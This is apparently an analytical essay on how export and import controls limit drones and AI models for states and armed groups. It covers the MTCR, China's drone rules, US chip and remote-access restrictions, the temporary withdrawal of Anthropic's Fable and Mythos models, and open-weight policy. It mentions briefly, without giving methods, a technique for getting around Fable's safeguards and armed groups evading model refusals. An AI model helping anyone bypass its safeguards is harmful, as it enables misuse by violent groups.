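The Houthis' long-range drones far exceed the 300-kilometre limit, but Iran, which supplies them, isn't a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Members apply the rules loosely because each writes its own export policy. According to Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, the United States reinterpreted the Category I rules in 2020 for drones slower than 800 kilometres per hour, which freed the Predator and the Reaper from the strictest limits. One aim was to "increase trade opportunities for US companies", according to Nonproliferation eLearning's *Uncrewed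 military systems*. A further change in 2025 was meant to speed up sales and make the United States "the premier drone provider", in the words of an official quoted in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*.

The United States had reason to worry about its competitors. allAfrica's *Sahel* lists 115 drone sales to African countries, of which Turkey made 32, China 27, Israel 18 and the United States 14. China, Israel, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, which are not members of the regime, made 61 of the sales, or 53 per cent. Turkey is a member, but its TB2 carries too little to count as Category I. American companies may have lost some sales because of their country's restraint, but it didn't keep large drones out of Africa.

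### Flight restrictions and China's export rules

Manufacturers can limit where a drone flies even after they sell it, as DJI did in Iraq and Syria in 2017. This is the closest a drone maker comes to taking its product back, but it affects only drones that run the company's software, so groups that build drones from parts can avoid it.

Manufacturers can also stop selling to a country, or lift their restrictions on where their drones can fly. DJI suspended sales to Russia and Ukraine in 2022, but both armies kept getting its drones through resellers. In 2025, DJI replaced its block on flights over restricted areas in the United States with a warning to the pilot.

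China's government has more influence than any one company, because most commercial drones and many of their parts come from Chinese factories. In September 2023 it began to require export licences for some of the more capable civilian drones and for parts such as certain engines and infrared cameras. A revision a year later added more parts but dropped temporary limits on some consumer models. The rules also forbid exporting any civilian drone that the seller knows is for military or terrorist use, but a seller may not know this, for example when a shop sells crop-spraying drones to a trader near the border.

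China's controls seem to work best when it has its own reasons to enforce them. When it tightened its border with Myanmar, where it had interests to protect, the rebels' costs roughly doubled. But over about the same period, goods from China made up a growing share of what inspectors seized on the way to the Houthis. China may see less reason to search every container bound for Yemen.

### Nigeria's import limits

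A country can also control imports. Nigeria tightly restricts imports of commercial and hobby drones and bans their use without official permission. Okafor (2026), in *How off-the-shelf drones are changing jihadist warfare in West Africa*, reported for the BBC that jihadists still got them through smuggling networks that cross the region's porous borders. ADF Magazine's *Nigerian Terrorists Increase COTS Armed Drone Use* (2026) cites a Nigerian newspaper's report that ISWAP acquired 35 quadcopters through routes around Lake Chad. A single pickup truck could carry that many. DW reports that ISWAP controls some smuggling routes and also loots equipment or finds it inside the country.

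LSE's *States must invest in drone research and development to tackle insecurity* (2022) predicted this, arguing that bans on drones for non-state actors would fail as bans on the AK-47 had. That is right if a ban is meant to keep armed groups from having any drones. But a shortage of drones already limits the Sahel's armed groups, so a ban that only makes drones scarcer and more expensive could still prevent some attacks, though nobody has measured whether Nigeria's ban does.

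### The chip gap between the United States and China

AI chips are much easier to control than quadcopters. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones, a single Taiwanese company manufactures them, and the most advanced machines for making them come from the Netherlands. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment since October 2022.

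The controls on chipmaking equipment may matter most, because they prevent China from simply copying the chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the US Council on Foreign Relations, argues that these controls have left China's leading chipmaker stuck with an older manufacturing process. It forecasts that, even on generous assumptions about production at Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, Huawei's output of computing power will fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, written for Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) similarly expect Huawei to produce about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

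Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the computing capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which is among the largest AI data centres in China. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, estimated how much power the buildings could use, and then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They put the campus's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

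The 90 per cent range for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, which would be between 3 and 12 per cent of Colossus 2. The gap is large even at the top of that range. But this comparison covers only two sites, and China could have many medium-sized ones.

Estimates for the two countries as a whole put the gap in compute well below 25 to one, partly because Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips and chips from other Chinese designers. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* gives the United States about seven times China's compute, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts the advantage at nine to one. Segal's figures for May 2025 implied five to one. The three estimates may measure different things, so they are weak evidence that the gap is growing.

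A sevenfold advantage in compute has given American companies a lead of only six to nine months in models, according to Freedom Frequency. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that the small lead doesn't mean the controls have failed, because controls affect a whole ecosystem more easily than a single training run. A country with a seventh of the compute can concentrate enough of it to train one excellent model, but has less left for experiments and for running the finished model.

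In a long war, running models could matter more than training them. Parrack argues that as AI improves, compute will increasingly provide speed and manpower, because a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and, if necessary, more AI workers for its military. On this view, export controls would matter most in the future.

RAND also criticises how the United States has applied its rules, saying that officials took months to act after warnings and did "too little, too late". CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* argues that blocking particular chips might gain time, but that keeping foreign talent and investing in education and research would do more to keep the United States ahead.

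### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could rent them remotely in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this. According to BIS (2026), it brings the limits on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million points on a US measure of total processing performance. An H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, less than 1 per cent of the estimated capacity at Horinger. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by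 spreading a customer's compute across several buildings.

The rule also applies if the use changes after the sale, and data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The United States can't recall the chips, but it can threaten to deny an operator the next shipment. The United States also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass them on.

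It is too early to measure the effect, but The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely.

The rule could therefore slow armed groups indirectly, by delaying the open-weight models they can download. It would not stop them from running models that already exist. A group could run Kimi K2 on 17 gaming cards, whose combined performance is only about 1 per cent of the rule's threshold. ISWAP could probably smuggle that many cards if it can smuggle 35 quadcopters.

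### How the United States withdrew two models

A developer can withdraw a closed model at any time because the model runs on computers the developer controls. On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has safeguards for public use and Mythos has fewer. *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a directive to halt foreign use, but American customers lost access too.

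The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) carries Reuters' account of how the order ended. The government first let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on procedures for future models. The company also blocked the technique it believed had prompted the order, a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. A source at the company said the software flaws found with this technique were already known and had been fixed.

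No drone exporter has ever recalled a product this completely. However, open-weight models limit how long such an order can be effective. By mid-October anyone could download GLM-5.3, which had beaten Fable 5 on one test of finding known flaws in software. Even a permanent ban on Fable would have restricted access to that ability for only about four months. On Epoch AI's wider measure of hacking ability, the delay would have been six or seven months.

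The order also showed how informal the American system is. Trump had just signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework under which developers can show the government their models up to 30 days before release. Critics said the choice of "trusted" organisations was unfair and opaque, and Hendrix saw the episode as further evidence that the United States needs more stable regulation. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The government still hadn't published the framework in October, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing them with other governments.

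### Published weights

The November chip rule also removed the US export category for model weights, which the government had created in January 2025 and stopped enforcing a few months later. The category never applied to published weights, so removing it does not change what armed groups can download.

Some American lawyers have looked for other ways to regulate open models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that Supreme Court rulings have left the US government little room to regulate open models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as constitutionally protected speech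 and recommends building speech protections into any licensing system.

Solving these problems would still leave the leading open models, which are Chinese, available. When the United States lifted its order against Anthropic, Isaac Harris, head of a non-profit working on AI and national security, told Reuters it was unclear how the government would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees proposed barring Chinese open models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open alternatives, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Such a ban might protect American companies from hidden flaws in the models, but it can't stop anyone in Mali from downloading them. Better American open models could even give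 armed groups more models to choose from.

China could do much more, since it could stop its companies from publishing new weights. The export controls it proposed in October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies but would restrict such releases only slightly. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they exempt technology that is already public, including through open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for future open-source exports. China couldn't withdraw what is already public anyway, but the simpler licensing suggests that it wants its companies to keep publishing. It could still refuse a licence for a particular release.

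### The case for non-proliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case for treating AI like nuclear material. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. They argue that AI could help "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, make biological weapons or attack infrastructure such as power grids. All governments, even rival ones, have an interest in preventing this. To restrain the superpowers themselves, the paper proposes deterrence rather than non-proliferation, with each superpower threatening to sabotage any rival project that might lead to domination.

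They compare AI chips to uranium, because governments that controlled uranium could limit who built a bomb. They propose three kinds of control:

- **Compute security.** Governments would keep track of where advanced chips are, through inventories, checks on shipments and chips that report their location.
- **Information security.** Developers would protect the weights of the most advanced models from theft.
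- **AI security.** Companies would detect and refuse dangerous requests, as firms that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens.

The comparison between chips and uranium is strongest for training frontier models, which takes thousands of chips from a few suppliers. But each new bomb needs more uranium, while developers can copy a trained model for almost nothing, so limiting chips does less to stop the model from spreading.

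Protecting weights from theft also helps only if the owner wants to keep them secret. It could stop a group from stealing Fable, but not from downloading GLM-5.3 a few months later. Model refusals are a weak barrier too, since Boko Haram's factions got around them even on closed models. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that open-weight AI increases the risks.

The controls can still help. They are meant above all to prevent a biological attack, and a delay of several months could be valuable if governments use it to prepare. Chips also limit how many copies of a model anyone can run. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a nation's power will depend on both how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run it. An armed group with 17 gaming cards might run one copy of a good model, while a state with a large data centre could run thousands. Chip controls can therefore help a state keep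 its advantage in the number of copies it can run, even where they do little to limit how capable an armed group's model is.

### Does the state or the company hold the lead?

Private companies own the best American AI models and most of the chips that run them, although the argument for entrenchment usually treats the lead in AI as belonging to the United States. One of these companies, Anthropic, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a "supply-chain risk", which bars contractors from using its AI in their work for the US military.

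In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A month earlier, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

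The supplier of a closed model can cut off an enemy's access to it, but this control also makes an army that uses the model dependent on the supplier. Armies and rebel groups that use open-weight models don't have this dependence. Militaries therefore have a reason to want open models, or closed ones that they run themselves, even though such models are harder to keep from spreading.

The dispute shows that neither side fully controls the lead in AI. The government could order Anthropic to withdraw its models and exclude it from military work, but excluding it also meant losing access to some of the world's best AI. The Pentagon can turn to other American companies, so a refusal by Anthropic hurts it less than it would if Anthropic had no close competitors.

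Competition among companies also divides the country's compute. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States couldn't. If the United States had nine times as much compute as China, split equally among five companies, each company would have only 1.8 times China's pooled total. A state's share of the world's chips is therefore an upper limit on what it can use for one project.

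### Which controls slow whom

Export controls deny an opponent the complementary inputs it needs, and they work best when it needs large quantities of something that few suppliers make. Chip controls are therefore the most effective way to slow a rival state. They haven't stopped China from training models that are within months of the frontier, but they have probably limited how many models it can develop and run. The new rule on remote use should tighten that limit if the United States enforces it.

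Chip controls have a weaker effect on armed groups, which need few chips and can use models that others have trained. If the controls delay the next Chinese open model by six months, armed groups and Mali's army will both wait six months longer for it, so the delay mainly helps states that have access to closed models.

China's clampdown on drones for Myanmar's rebels is the control that has most clearly hurt an armed group. It worked because the rebels needed a constant supply of drones and China wanted to stop them. An armed group that has downloaded an AI model needs no further supply. China could still deny it better models, but so far has shown little interest in doing so.

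Orders to withdraw closed models affect both rivals and armed groups, but only until an open model is as capable. Import bans like Nigeria's may reduce the number of drones a group gets. The missile regime does almost nothing to limit small drones. A US ban on using Chinese open models at home would not slow China's army or an armed group abroad.
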